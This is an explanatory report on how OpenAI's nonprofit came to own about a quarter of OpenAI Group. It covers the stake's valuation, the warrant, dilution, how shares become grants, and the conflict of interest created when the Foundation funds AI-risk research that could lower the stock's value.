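# The OpenAI Foundation's Stake in OpenAI and Conflicts of Interest in Its Grantmaking

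## How OpenAI's nonprofit came to own part of a company

The OpenAI Foundation is an American nonprofit that controls OpenAI Group, the company that makes ChatGPT. Since October 2025 it has also owned about a quarter of the company, and it has pledged $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience", its name for work that reduces the risks of AI. Nearly all of its wealth is OpenAI stock. Some potential grantees test OpenAI's models for dangers, investigate the company, or argue for laws that would restrict it, and the stock may lose value if they do that work well.

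The arrangement grew out of a decade of changes of plan, most of which OpenAI's leaders made in order to raise money.

### From donations to capped profits

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research lab, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) said its goal was to advance digital intelligence for the good of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The nonprofit form suited that aim because a nonprofit has no shares or owners and must spend what it takes in on its stated purpose. A share is part of a company's ownership, and it entitles the holder to a proportional part of whatever the company pays out to its owners, and usually to a vote.

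The founding donors committed $1 billion, but OpenAI (2024) put the donations it received in cash at $137 million, less than a third of it from Musk. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also gave credits for computing time. By 2019 the lab's leaders had concluded that they would need roughly $10 billion, more than donors would supply, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

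So they set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money, and put the nonprofit's board in charge of it. OpenAI (2019) called the result a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn up to an agreed multiple of what they put in, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. The multiple was 100 for the first round of investors. TechCrunch explained at the time that someone who invested $10 million would hit the cap once the investment had returned $1 billion. If it returned $1.5 billion, the nonprofit would collect the last $500 million.

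The nonprofit would therefore be paid last. It would receive nothing from its claim on the surplus unless the company succeeded on an enormous scale, in which case it might receive more than everyone else combined. In STVP's *Corporate structure for AI companies* (2023), a clip from Stanford's entrepreneurship program, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever said the company was intended to become a nonprofit again once it had paid what it owed investors and employees.

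OpenAI negotiated the caps separately with each investor. An online post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, collects press reports from 2023 that the caps would rise by 20 percent a year starting in 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate a cap doubles in under four years, so the amount investors could receive before money started to reach the nonprofit would have kept growing.

Under the 2019 terms, only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in the subsidiary. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict, including payouts to investors.

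In November 2023 the board used its control over the company to dismiss Altman as chief executive. He returned five days later, after pressure from employees and investors. Microsoft's chief executive mediated, and Microsoft had a large financial interest in the outcome. It invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI from 2019 onwards and reportedly had a claim to about 49 percent of its profits, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake*. The nonprofit had legal power over the company, but people with money in the company could make that power very hard to use.

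### The plan to end nonprofit control, and its reversal

In December 2024 OpenAI published a plan for the nonprofit to give up that power. The subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. The corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would receive shares in it, hire a staff, and do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI said it was proposing the change because it needed far more capital than it had imagined, and investors putting in such sums wanted conventional shares.

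Critics worried mainly that generous grants might become a substitute for the nonprofit's control of the company, rather than objecting to the charity work itself. The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024) reported that Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, feared a well-funded nonprofit on the side would give the business too much room to turn into a "normal company".

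In the United States a charity's beneficiaries are the public at large, who mostly cannot sue it, so state attorneys general enforce its purpose on their behalf. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI's nonprofit is registered, and California, where it is based, had authority over OpenAI. In April 2025 Not For Private Gain, a campaign of former OpenAI employees and outside advocates, urged both to step in. *An Open Letter* from the campaign argued that they would lose their power to protect OpenAI's charitable purpose if the plan went through. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) later explained why: if an ordinary public benefit corporation grossly disregards its mission, only its shareholders can act.

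On 5 May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, attributed the decision to conversations with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. OpenAI kept the financial half of its December plan, under which ordinary stock would replace the profit caps and the nonprofit would become a large shareholder. In a letter to employees that OpenAI (2025) published with the announcement, Altman wrote that the caps had made sense when a single AGI effort looked likely to dominate, but no longer did with many strong companies in the field.

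That argument has merit if competition holds profits below the caps, because the nonprofit's claim to the surplus would then be worth little. But if one company pulls far ahead, the claim could be worth trillions. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* recounts that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz took this second possibility seriously enough to argue that a fair exchange would leave the nonprofit with more than half of the company.

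The nonprofit got about half of that. In September, Taylor (2025) announced in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* that the stake would exceed $100 billion. The recapitalization, which exchanged the old profit rights for ordinary shares, closed on 28 October 2025, after both attorneys general had secured commitments from OpenAI and agreed not to oppose it. The nonprofit was renamed the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26 percent of the shares at closing, Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and current and former employees and other investors held 47 percent.

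Not For Private Gain compared the old structure, the abandoned plan and the final deal. The table condenses its findings on control and money.

| | Structure from 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Deal of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control of the business | Full, at the level of management | None beyond a minority shareholder's vote | Appoints the directors; has approval rights over safety and security decisions |
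| Does the mission outrank profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's financial claim | About 2% of the equity, by press reports, plus all profit above the caps | Roughly 9–19% of the equity, by press reports | 26% of the equity, plus a right to more shares if the price rises far enough |

As the nonprofit's control narrowed, its shareholding grew. Its claim on profits above a distant cap was replaced by ordinary shares, which can change in value as soon as a product launch slips or a damaging report comes out. Such events hardly affect the value of a claim like the earlier one. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, presented the change as the gain for the nonprofit, which now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". The change also gave the nonprofit a much more immediate interest in the company's fortunes.

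The new name can mislead, because American tax law divides charities into public charities and private foundations, and either kind can call itself a "foundation." A public charity typically gets its support from many donors or from the public it serves. A private foundation typically gets its money from one person, family or company. Private foundations must pay out a minimum amount each year and may own only a limited part of any business. Public charities generally face neither rule, which matters considerably for a charity with nearly all its wealth in a single company.

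### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who left the board in 2018, tried to undo the conversion in court. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), and in 2024 he sued, accusing Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of turning a charity into a money-making business behind his back. Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reported that he sought hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status; shortly before the trial he asked that any damages go to OpenAI's charity. On 18 May 2026 a jury in Oakland, California, took less than two hours to find unanimously that he had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk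 Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* notes that both claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, failed because of the time limit, so the court never decided whether the conversion had wronged the charity. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In late November 2026, *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that drew on Reuters, still gave the May defeat as the outcome; the next trial it described, set for March 2027, concerns a separate antitrust suit by Musk's companies. The ruling left OpenAI's structure and the Foundation's stake in place.

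### Controlling, owning and giving

The Foundation now controls OpenAI Group, owns part of it, and makes grants. It appoints the company's directors and can replace them, and its Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model. Because it owns part of the company, its wealth rises and falls with the company's value. Largely the same people are responsible for all three roles. When the recapitalization closed, every director of the Foundation except Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the company's board.

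OpenAI's leaders regard the combination as a strength. Taylor wrote that the better the company does, the more the stake is worth and the more the Foundation can spend on philanthropy. That seems right for much of the Foundation's giving. A grant to a medical researcher doesn't harm OpenAI's business, and a higher share price lets the Foundation make more of them.

Grants for work on AI's risks are a harder case. Suppose the Foundation pays a laboratory to test new models, and the laboratory finds that OpenAI's latest one gives real help to someone trying to make a pathogen. The grant has served its purpose, but the finding may also delay a product, frighten customers and strengthen the case for regulation, all of which could reduce the value of the Foundation's stake in OpenAI. Within weeks of the closing, Not For Private Gain warned that OpenAI might be biased against valuable technical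 research that could expose risks in its models. The group also saw a potential bias towards programs that respond to unemployment by teaching people to use ChatGPT.

This is a conflict of interest, meaning that a decision-maker has another interest that could influence a judgment they owe to someone else, whether or not it does. A judge who owns shares in a company has a conflict as soon as she is assigned a lawsuit against that company, even if she would decide it fairly. Courts therefore reassign such cases without first asking whether the judge is honest.

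Knowing what the Foundation owns and what it decides is enough to establish a conflict of interest. To prove bias, someone would have to show that the Foundation refused or weakened grants that a donor without the stake would have made. Such evidence is hard to find because rejected applicants seldom learn the real reason, and people who expect a refusal may never apply. A lack of proven bias is therefore only weak evidence that the Foundation is impartial, though it doesn't prove bias either.

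The usual remedy is for the person with the conflict to step aside, and OpenAI's 2019 voting rule applied this to directors who personally held a stake. This remedy is much less useful when the Foundation itself holds the stake, because even a director who owns no OpenAI shares has a duty to a charity whose budget depends on those shares. The recapitalization left open whether one body can control OpenAI Group, own a large part of it, and still fund people whose work may lower the company's value.

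## What the stake consists of and what it is worth

At the closing in October 2025, investors valued OpenAI Group at about $500 billion, so the Foundation's 26 percent was worth about $130 billion. Sherwood News reported that Microsoft's stake of roughly 27 percent was worth $135 billion. That left about $235 billion for employees and the other investors. Microsoft gave its percentage on an "as-converted diluted basis", which counts securities due to convert into shares as if they already had.

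The Foundation also owns a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price rises far enough. OpenAI describes the warrant as an addition to the Foundation's 26 percent stake. The warrant could be worth nothing or a very large amount.

### The 2025 tax filing

The first figures for both parts of the stake that look audited come from OpenAI's tax filing for 2025, which The New York Times obtained and reported on 1 December 2026. According to the extract in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), the nonprofit had about $14 million on hand at the start of 2025. On 31 December it held $140.2 billion in equity and rights to a further $26.8 billion in OpenAI shares. The total of $167 billion made it the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets, ahead of Harvard University and the two largest private foundations, the Lilly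 Endowment and the Gates Foundation.

The $14 million evidently left out the nonprofit's old claim on profits above the caps, which, unlike shares, had no market price, so the nonprofit didn't become 12,000 times richer in a year.

The $140.2 billion in the filing is about 8 percent more than the $130 billion that OpenAI announced in October. If the Foundation still held 26 percent at the end of the year, the filing implies that the whole company was worth about $539 billion.

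The "rights" worth $26.8 billion are almost certainly the warrant. OpenAI's account of its structure mentions no other right to further shares. The Times noted that the Foundation's 26 percent stake excluded the rights in the filing, and OpenAI's 26 percent figure excludes the warrant. A summary of the Times story on 凤凰网 uses the Chinese word for warrants, 认股权证. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) gives the same two amounts but doesn't identify the rights. None of these reports quotes the filing's description of the rights, so they could be some other arrangement, though there is no public evidence of one.

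### How the warrant works

A warrant lets its holder buy shares at a price fixed in advance. If the market price ends up higher than that, the holder gains the difference on each share; otherwise, the holder has no reason to use the warrant, and it expires worthless.

OpenAI says the Foundation will receive "significant additional equity" if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, in October 2040. The more the price exceeds that threshold at that time, the more shares the Foundation gets.

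An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose a share cost $100 at the closing, the set price is $1,000, and the warrant covers 10 million shares. Suppose also that the company pays the Foundation's gain in stock, so the Foundation needs no cash to buy shares.

| Share price in 2040 | Gain on each share covered | Shares the Foundation receives |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | None | None |
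| $1,000 | None | None |
| $1,100 | $100 | 0.9 million |
| $2,000 | $1,000 | 5 million |
| $5,000 | $4,000 | 8 million |

At a share price of $1,100, the Foundation gains $100 on each of 10 million shares, or $1 billion, enough to buy about 0.9 million shares at that price. At $2,000, the gain is $10 billion, enough to buy 5 million shares.

The warrant adds value only if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold, which would take average growth of more than 16.6 percent a year for 15 years. If the price rose ninefold, the Foundation's original shares would be worth $1.17 trillion and the warrant would be worth nothing. This threshold gives the Foundation an incentive to favor very fast growth.

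OpenAI has described the trigger in slightly different ways. In his announcement, Taylor called it a "valuation milestone", but the detailed terms refer to the share price. A company can raise its total valuation by selling more shares at the same price, which would bring the Foundation no closer to a payout. Descriptions of the timing also differ. Not For Private Gain says the warrant pays out if the shares rise at least tenfold over the next 15 years, which could be read to include a temporary peak. OpenAI's explanation refers to the price at expiration. On that reading, the Foundation would get nothing if the price rose twelvefold by 2035 and then fell to eight times its starting level by 2040.

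OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers, an omission that Transformer called conspicuous when the deal closed. If the rights listed in the tax filing are the warrant, their value gives a rough minimum. A right to buy a share can't be worth more than the share itself, so rights worth $26.8 billion must cover shares worth at least that much, or about 5 percent of the company at its implied year-end value. The warrant probably covers well over 5 percent, because a right that pays only after a tenfold rise should be worth much less today than a share.

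### A smaller percentage of a larger company

When a company raises money by selling new shares, existing owners who don't buy any end up with a smaller percentage, which is called dilution. Microsoft said its stake had been 32.5 percent before the effect of OpenAI's recent funding rounds, compared with 27 percent at the closing. An owner can keep its percentage by buying enough of the new shares, but the Foundation has little money to do so.

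Dilution doesn't necessarily make the owner poorer. At the end of March 2026, OpenAI completed a deal to raise $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. If that valuation includes the new money, as such figures usually do, the existing shares were worth $730 billion, up from $500 billion at the closing.

In a simplified example, OpenAI has 1,000 shares at the closing and the Foundation holds 260 of them, each worth $500 million. By March each share is worth $730 million, so the investors' $122 billion buys 167 new ones. The Foundation still has 260 shares, but the total is now 1,167. Its stake falls from 26% to about 22.3%, while the value of its shares rises from $130 billion to $190 billion.

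The actual percentage depends on when the investors pay. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reported that $35 billion of Amazon's $50 billion was contingent on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. If OpenAI has not yet issued shares for that $35 billion, the Foundation's stake after the round was closer to 23 percent.

By September, OpenAI was in early talks about another private round at a valuation of $1.2 trillion or more, according to The Information's *OpenAI's Next Round*. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that investors sent the first $11 billion on 6 November and that OpenAI could raise up to $9 billion more. The round is small compared with the company's value, so it dilutes the Foundation's holding by less than 2 percent.

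| | Valuation of OpenAI Group | Foundation's percentage | Value of its shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing, October 2025 | $500 billion | 26% | $130 billion |
| End of March 2026 | $852 billion | 22–23% (estimate) | $190 billion (estimate) |
| November 2026 | $1.25 trillion | 22–23% (estimate) | $275–290 billion (estimate) |

The 2026 estimates are probably a little high because they include new shares from only the two big funding rounds. OpenAI also gives shares to employees and can issue them to pay for acquisitions. Each additional 1 percent of new shares would lower the November estimate by nearly $3 billion.

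The company's valuation is 2.5 times what it was at the closing, but the share price has only slightly more than doubled because there are now more shares. To trigger the warrant, the share price would have to reach between four and five times its current level by 2040, which means rising 11 to 12 percent a year. At that price, with today's number of shares, the company would be worth nearly $6 trillion.

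All of these values are based on the price a small group of investors paid for a small part of the company. OpenAI received $11 billion in November for less than 1 percent of the company, and the $1.25 trillion valuation applies the same price to every share. The Foundation might not be able to sell its holding at that price.

The price could also fall. Deutscher put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $50 billion at the end of the third quarter, 77 percent higher than a year earlier, so investors were paying about 25 times revenue. On 4 December, EconoTimes reported that annualized revenue had not grown in the following two months and that quarterly performance was nearly 20 percent below the company's internal projections. OpenAI has also committed to spend more than $665 billion on chips and data centers, which makes further share sales likely. A 10 percent fall in the share price would reduce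 the value of the Foundation's stake by more than $27 billion, which is more than the $25 billion it has pledged to give away.

A stock market listing would give OpenAI's shares a daily price. OpenAI filed for one confidentially in June 2026, Altman later ruled out going public that year, and the company now plans to list in 2027. US companies can submit a draft prospectus to the securities regulator confidentially, but they must publish it before they start marketing the shares. The public version must name the largest shareholders, so it should give the Foundation's exact percentage in place of these estimates.

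The Foundation keeps its right to appoint the company's directors even if its stake is diluted, because that right comes from a separate class of stock, Class N. Under OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), only the Foundation's board can decide to give up that right.

### Did the nonprofit get a fair price?

The nonprofit received 26 percent of OpenAI and a warrant in exchange for its old claim on profits above the caps. Whether that was a fair exchange depends mainly on how likely OpenAI was to make enormous profits.

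Before the closing, Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, argued that a fair deal would give the nonprofit more than half of the shares. His post after the closing, *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, uses as one starting point an estimate by the financial columnist Matt Levine that the old caps let investors collect about $272 billion in total.

The next table applies Levine's estimate to different amounts that OpenAI might pay its owners over its lifetime. It leaves out the warrant, the nonprofit's small earlier equity holding and any later dilution.

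| Total paid to owners | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Nonprofit's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $0 | $52 billion |
| $500 billion | $228 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $728 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.7 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

On these numbers the new deal is better for the nonprofit only if the total stays below about $370 billion.

Mowshowitz's claim can hold even if enormous profits are unlikely. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that OpenAI pays out $300 billion and a 10 percent chance that it pays out $5 trillion. The average payout is $770 billion. Under the caps, the nonprofit's average share would be about $498 billion, or 65 percent of the total, and nearly all of that would come from the $5 trillion case. With 26 percent of the shares, its average would be $200 billion. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's actual prospects are similar,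 because most of the money it might make comes from outcomes where profits exceed $1 trillion.

OpenAI's leaders used to describe the company in much the same way. Mowshowitz quotes Brockman's earlier statement that if OpenAI succeeded, "all but a fraction" of the value would be returned to the world. He also cites the journalist Garrison Lovely, who used the economist Anton Korinek's models of AGI to value OpenAI at $30.9 trillion. In that scenario, Microsoft would have received less than 1 percent under the caps. Mowshowitz calls the calculation "deeply silly", and his argument works with much smaller numbers.

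His estimate of the loss is harder to accept as it stands. He puts it above $250 billion and sees a plausible case for more than $500 billion. He initially thought that the $500 billion valuation excluded the nonprofit's interest, but later corrected this. Because the valuation covers the whole company, the nonprofit could not have lost more than $500 billion at that valuation. A loss of $250 billion would mean that it should have received about three quarters of the company. The lower figure fits better with the $1 trillion valuation that OpenAI reportedly hoped for in a public listing. At that valuation, half the company would be worth $500 billion and a 26 percent stake $260 billion, a difference of $240 billion.

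The size of the caps also matters a great deal. Mowshowitz thought Levine's estimate of $272 billion was too low even when Levine made it, and OpenAI has since raised more money from investors with claims of their own. If the caps rose by the reported 20 percent a year, $272 billion would grow to about $1.2 trillion in eight years. OpenAI would then have to pay out nearly $1.6 trillion before the old arrangement became better for the nonprofit.

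OpenAI also had practical reasons to make a deal. According to Sherwood News, it faced a year-end deadline, and missing it could have cost the company a $20 billion investment from SoftBank and damaged its partnership with Microsoft. Mowshowitz accepts that new investors might insist on uncapped shares, but he sees no reason to lift the caps on money already invested. He also doubts that investors who bought in at a valuation below $200 billion would have asked for refunds when the company was worth $500 billion. This is a good reply about refunds, though it is less convincing for investors who had promised money but not yet paid it.

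OpenAI defends the exchange by pointing to the shares, the warrant and the control that the nonprofit kept. The shares give the Foundation money earlier and even if OpenAI is less successful, a real gain over a claim that might never have paid anything. They don't replace what the Foundation lost if OpenAI does extremely well, which the warrant is meant to do.

The tax filing provides the best public evidence on whether the warrant does this. Adding the warrant's apparent value of $26.8 billion to the shares brings the Foundation's holding to the equivalent of about 31 percent of the company at the end of 2025, well short of half. That value may be too low if Mowshowitz is right about OpenAI's prospects, because his case depends on extreme outcomes to which an appraiser using ordinary assumptions about share prices would give little weight. He also doubts that OpenAI would honor the warrant.

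The warrant also matters for OpenAI's claim that the Foundation is "positioned to be the single largest long-term beneficiary" of its success. At the closing, Microsoft owned slightly more shares than the Foundation. If both kept their holdings and the price rose less than tenfold, Microsoft would gain more.

The nonprofit already had control, and in a stronger form, so it is odd to count control as payment. The argument makes more sense when the deal is compared with the December 2024 plan, under which the nonprofit would have lost control and received a stake that press reports put at about $30 billion. Mowshowitz agrees that the final deal was much better than that plan, but he compares accepting it to being grateful to a mugger who takes only half of your money. He is more positive about the terms on control, writing that they matter more than the nonprofit's share of the profits if they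 last and the board uses them well.

The deal's approvals don't show whether the price was fair. The Foundation's board approved the terms unanimously with advice from independent financial advisers, but nearly all of its members were also going to sit on the company's board. The California Attorney General agreed not to object, based on OpenAI's representation that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. The agreement states that his office relied solely on OpenAI's information and representations, and it contains no valuation.

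Not For Private Gain sensibly suggests comparing the expected value of the old claim with that of the new stake and warrant, using the financial projections OpenAI has shown to investors. Outsiders can't do this without the terms of the caps and the warrant. Based on public information, the exchange looks poor for the nonprofit if OpenAI's leaders were right about how much AGI would be worth, and quite good if OpenAI becomes an ordinary successful technology company. OpenAI's rise in value to $1.25 trillion in about a year makes the first possibility easier to believe, although investors might have put in less money if their returns had still been capped.

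## How shares become grants, and how fast

OpenAI isn't listed on a stock exchange, and charities can't pay their staff with its shares, so the Foundation has to turn part of its stake into cash, or get cash from somewhere else, before it can make large grants. Vox's *OpenAI accidentally built one of the world’s richest charities. Now what?* (2026) noted that the shares are hard to sell, which limits how quickly the Foundation can give money away, but that limit is well above what it gives now.

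### Four sources of cash

The Foundation could sell shares privately. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly closes new $6.6B secondary sale at $500B valuation* (2025), current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of stock to a group of investors shortly before the recapitalization closed. OpenAI had planned for up to $10.3 billion, but the employees chose to keep the rest. Thrive Capital, one of OpenAI's closest backers, was also selling part of its stake, according to Stanciuc's *Thrive Capital’s first investor letter shows how completely OpenAI has come to* (2026).

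Private investors' demand for OpenAI shares is limited. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that OpenAI had wanted to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but lowered its target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion after investors showed less interest than it expected. If the Foundation sold shares at the same time, it would compete with the company for the same investors' money. Nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would have to weigh the interests of both.

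An initial public offering (IPO), in which a company first lists its shares on a stock exchange, would make selling much easier. But the banks that manage an IPO usually ask existing owners to sign a lock-up, a promise not to sell, typically for 180 days, so that heavy selling doesn't push down the price. OpenAI now expects to list in the first half of 2027. With a standard lock-up, the Foundation could start selling on the exchange in the second half of that year.

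US securities rules also restrict sales by anyone who controls a listed company. In any three months, such an owner can sell up to 1 percent of the company's shares or the average weekly trading volume, whichever is greater, unless it registers a separate offering. For a company worth $1.25 trillion, 1 percent is $12.5 billion, so this rule would let the Foundation sell about $50 billion of stock a year. Inside information is a bigger practical problem, because the Foundation's directors often know about unreleased models and unpublished results, and they couldn't lawfully trade on that knowledge. Owners in this position commonly set up a selling plan months in advance and then don't change it.

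Altman told Fortune in September 2026 that "everything happening with safety" made it a bad moment to go public (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). By delaying the listing, these safety concerns also delayed the Foundation's easiest way to pay for safety work.

Borrowing against the shares is faster, though lenders usually advance only a fraction of the value of shares that have no public price. The Foundation would also owe interest, and it has little income to pay it with. At 8 percent, a plausible rate chosen for illustration, interest on a $1 billion loan would be $80 million a year, about twice what the Foundation granted in 2025. If the share price fell sharply, the lender could demand repayment and force the Foundation to sell shares while the price was low.

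The last source is the company itself, which could pay a dividend, make a donation or buy back some of the Foundation's shares. Dividends work well for Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls a very profitable drugmaker and can fund research without giving up its ownership. OpenAI, by contrast, was expected to have a cash shortfall of $45 billion in 2026, according to a headline in the German magazine Dr. Web. In the same magazine, Dobler (2026) noted in *OpenAI Foundation ist mit 167 Milliarden Dollar die größte gemeinnützige Organisation* that little of the stake is available as money. A dividend would also be expensive, because all of OpenAI's owners now hold the same type of stock. To get $1 billion to the Foundation, which has about 22.5 percent of the shares, the company would have to pay out $4.4 billion. A donation or a buyback would avoid paying the other owners, but it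 would still use cash that the company is raising from investors.

### What has paid for the grants so far

The nonprofit had about $14 million on hand at the start of 2025 and awarded about $41 million in grants that year. At least $27 million must therefore have come from elsewhere or still been owed to grantees at the end of the year. Outside donors are an unlikely source, since Beaty (2026), in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*, found that the nonprofit received just $4,433 in contributions in 2024.

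The money for the 2025 grants most likely came from the company as cash. The Foundation received its shares on 28 October and announced nearly all of the year's grants on 3 December, which left five weeks to arrange a sale or a loan. Press reports on the tax filing don't mention either. This inference is weaker for 2026, when the Foundation paid out hundreds of millions of dollars. Private investors were buying OpenAI stock on a large scale that year, and the Foundation could have sold some of its own.

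The Foundation's tax return for 2025 should settle the question, because the form has separate lines for donations and for the proceeds of selling securities, and a schedule for dealings with related organizations such as OpenAI Group. US charities must show their returns to anyone who asks. The return for 2026 may not appear until November 2027, the usual extended deadline.

The source of the Foundation's money matters to grantees. If the company provides cash each year, its executives can influence the Foundation's budget even if they never see a grant application. The Foundation can fund grants without relying on yearly payments from the company if it sells shares and keeps the proceeds.

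### From $7.6 million to $1 billion

Before 2019 the nonprofit ran the research lab itself, and in 2018 it spent $51 million. After OpenAI moved its work into the for-profit subsidiary, the nonprofit's expenses fell to $3.3 million in 2019, Beaty reported. The nonprofit made $7.6 million in grants in 2024.

Nearly all of the $41 million in 2025 came from a single round of grants to 208 community organizations, averaging about $195,000 each. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) described the round as OpenAI's largest outside philanthropic commitment up to that point.

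The Foundation made a much larger promise on 24 March 2026, when Taylor wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and community programs.

The Foundation seems to have kept that promise early, at least in commitments. On 4 December, Eastmoney's *OpenAI基金会据悉持有价值1670亿美元股份 跻身全美最大慈善机构之列* (2026) reported that it had approved $1 billion in grant commitments "in the past eight months" and had paid out hundreds of millions. 凤凰网 gave the same figures in an article based on The New York Times' 1 December report about the tax filing, so the Times is probably the original source, though the extract from its report on Slashdot doesn't include the figures. Eight months before 1 December is 1 April, so the period begins about a week after Taylor's promise and leaves out the community grants of 2025.

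A foundation may approve a grant well before it finishes paying it. For example, a foundation that approves $30 million for a research institute may send $10 million a year for three years and hold back later payments if the work goes badly. "Hundreds of millions" could mean $200 million or $900 million, which is too wide a range to show whether the Foundation will also have paid out $1 billion by March 2027.

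The Foundation's earlier $25 billion pledge, made in October 2025 for health and AI resilience, has no deadline. OpenAI declined to give a timeline when the Chronicle of Philanthropy asked for one (*Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*, 2026). At $1 billion a year, the pledge would take 25 years to fulfill.

Even that may be too optimistic, because grants for jobs and community programs fall outside the pledge. Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) listed what the Foundation had announced or planned by June 2026:

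| Program | Amount | Counts toward the $25 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| Life sciences | $100 million | Yes |
| AI resilience | More than $130 million | Yes |
| Jobs and the economy | $250 million | No |
| Community grants for 2026 | $59.5 million | No |

Only about $230 million of this $540 million counts toward the $25 billion pledge. If the Foundation kept to that mix and gave $1 billion a year, it would need nearly 60 years to fulfill the pledge. The mix will probably change, since these were early announcements and the Foundation had approved much more money by December. But a timetable for the pledge would have to count only grants for health and AI resilience, because the $1 billion a year also includes other giving.

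### The rules for private foundations

Most large American foundations can't choose such a slow pace. In 1969 Congress wrote special rules for private foundations, partly because wealthy families were using foundations to keep control of companies while giving little to charity. One rule now requires a private foundation to spend about 5 percent of its investment assets on charitable purposes each year. Grants and the reasonable costs of running the charitable work count toward the minimum. A foundation that falls short owes a tax of 30 percent on the missing amount, and more if it still doesn't make up the shortfall.

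Another rule generally bars a private foundation and its insiders, such as its directors and major donors, from together owning more than 20 percent of a company's voting stock. The limit rises to 35 percent if outsiders control the company. A foundation that receives a larger holding as a gift normally has five years to sell the excess.

The Foundation held 26 percent of OpenAI Group at the closing and holds an estimated 22 to 23 percent now, so it would probably have to sell some shares to meet the 20 percent limit. It might avoid this because the law exempts businesses that directly carry out a foundation's charitable purpose, and OpenAI says its company exists to serve the nonprofit's mission. The tax authorities would have to decide whether selling ChatGPT subscriptions qualifies for that exemption.

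None of this applies at present, because the Foundation is legally a public charity. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported this status but not its legal basis. Universities and hospitals qualify because of what they do. Other charities usually have to show that the public supports them, most often by getting at least a third of their support from the general public or government over five years. Under that test, money from a single private donor counts as public support only up to 2 percent of the charity's total support. A charity that gets less than a third can still qualify with 10 percent if it meets other conditions. The Foundation's tax return has to state which basis it uses and show the calculation.

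If the Foundation relies on this test, the source of its cash could affect its legal status. The calculation excludes profits from selling shares, so the Foundation could sell billions of dollars of stock without lowering its level of public support. Nearly all the money from dividends and large donations from OpenAI Group would count against it. A charity that fails the test two years in a row generally becomes a private foundation, with a minimum payout and a limit on business holdings. This gives the Foundation a good reason to sell shares instead of relying on money from the company.

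Congress gave public charities more freedom than private foundations because it assumed that public charities answer to many donors or to the people who use their services. The OpenAI Foundation received $4,433 from donors in 2024 and ended 2025 with a $167 billion stake in a single company, so it looks much more like the private foundations Congress was worried about.

The next table compares several rates of giving with the Foundation's assets at the end of 2025. The last column assumes that every dollar counts toward the pledge.

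| Rate of giving | Amount per year | Payout rate on $167 billion | Time to give $25 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants awarded in 2025 | $41 million | 0.02% | About 610 years |
| Promise of March 2026 | $1 billion | 0.6% | 25 years |
| Approvals from April to November 2026, as a yearly rate | $1.5 billion | 0.9% | About 17 years |
| Minimum for a private foundation | $8.35 billion | 5% | 3 years |

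The comparison is slightly unfair to the Foundation, because a private foundation has until the end of the following year to meet each year's minimum. If the rule applied, the Foundation would have until December 2027 to distribute the amount for 2026. But that amount would be higher than $8.35 billion, because the rule uses the average value over the year and the shares rose steeply in 2026. Five percent of November's estimated value of $275 billion to $290 billion is about $14 billion.

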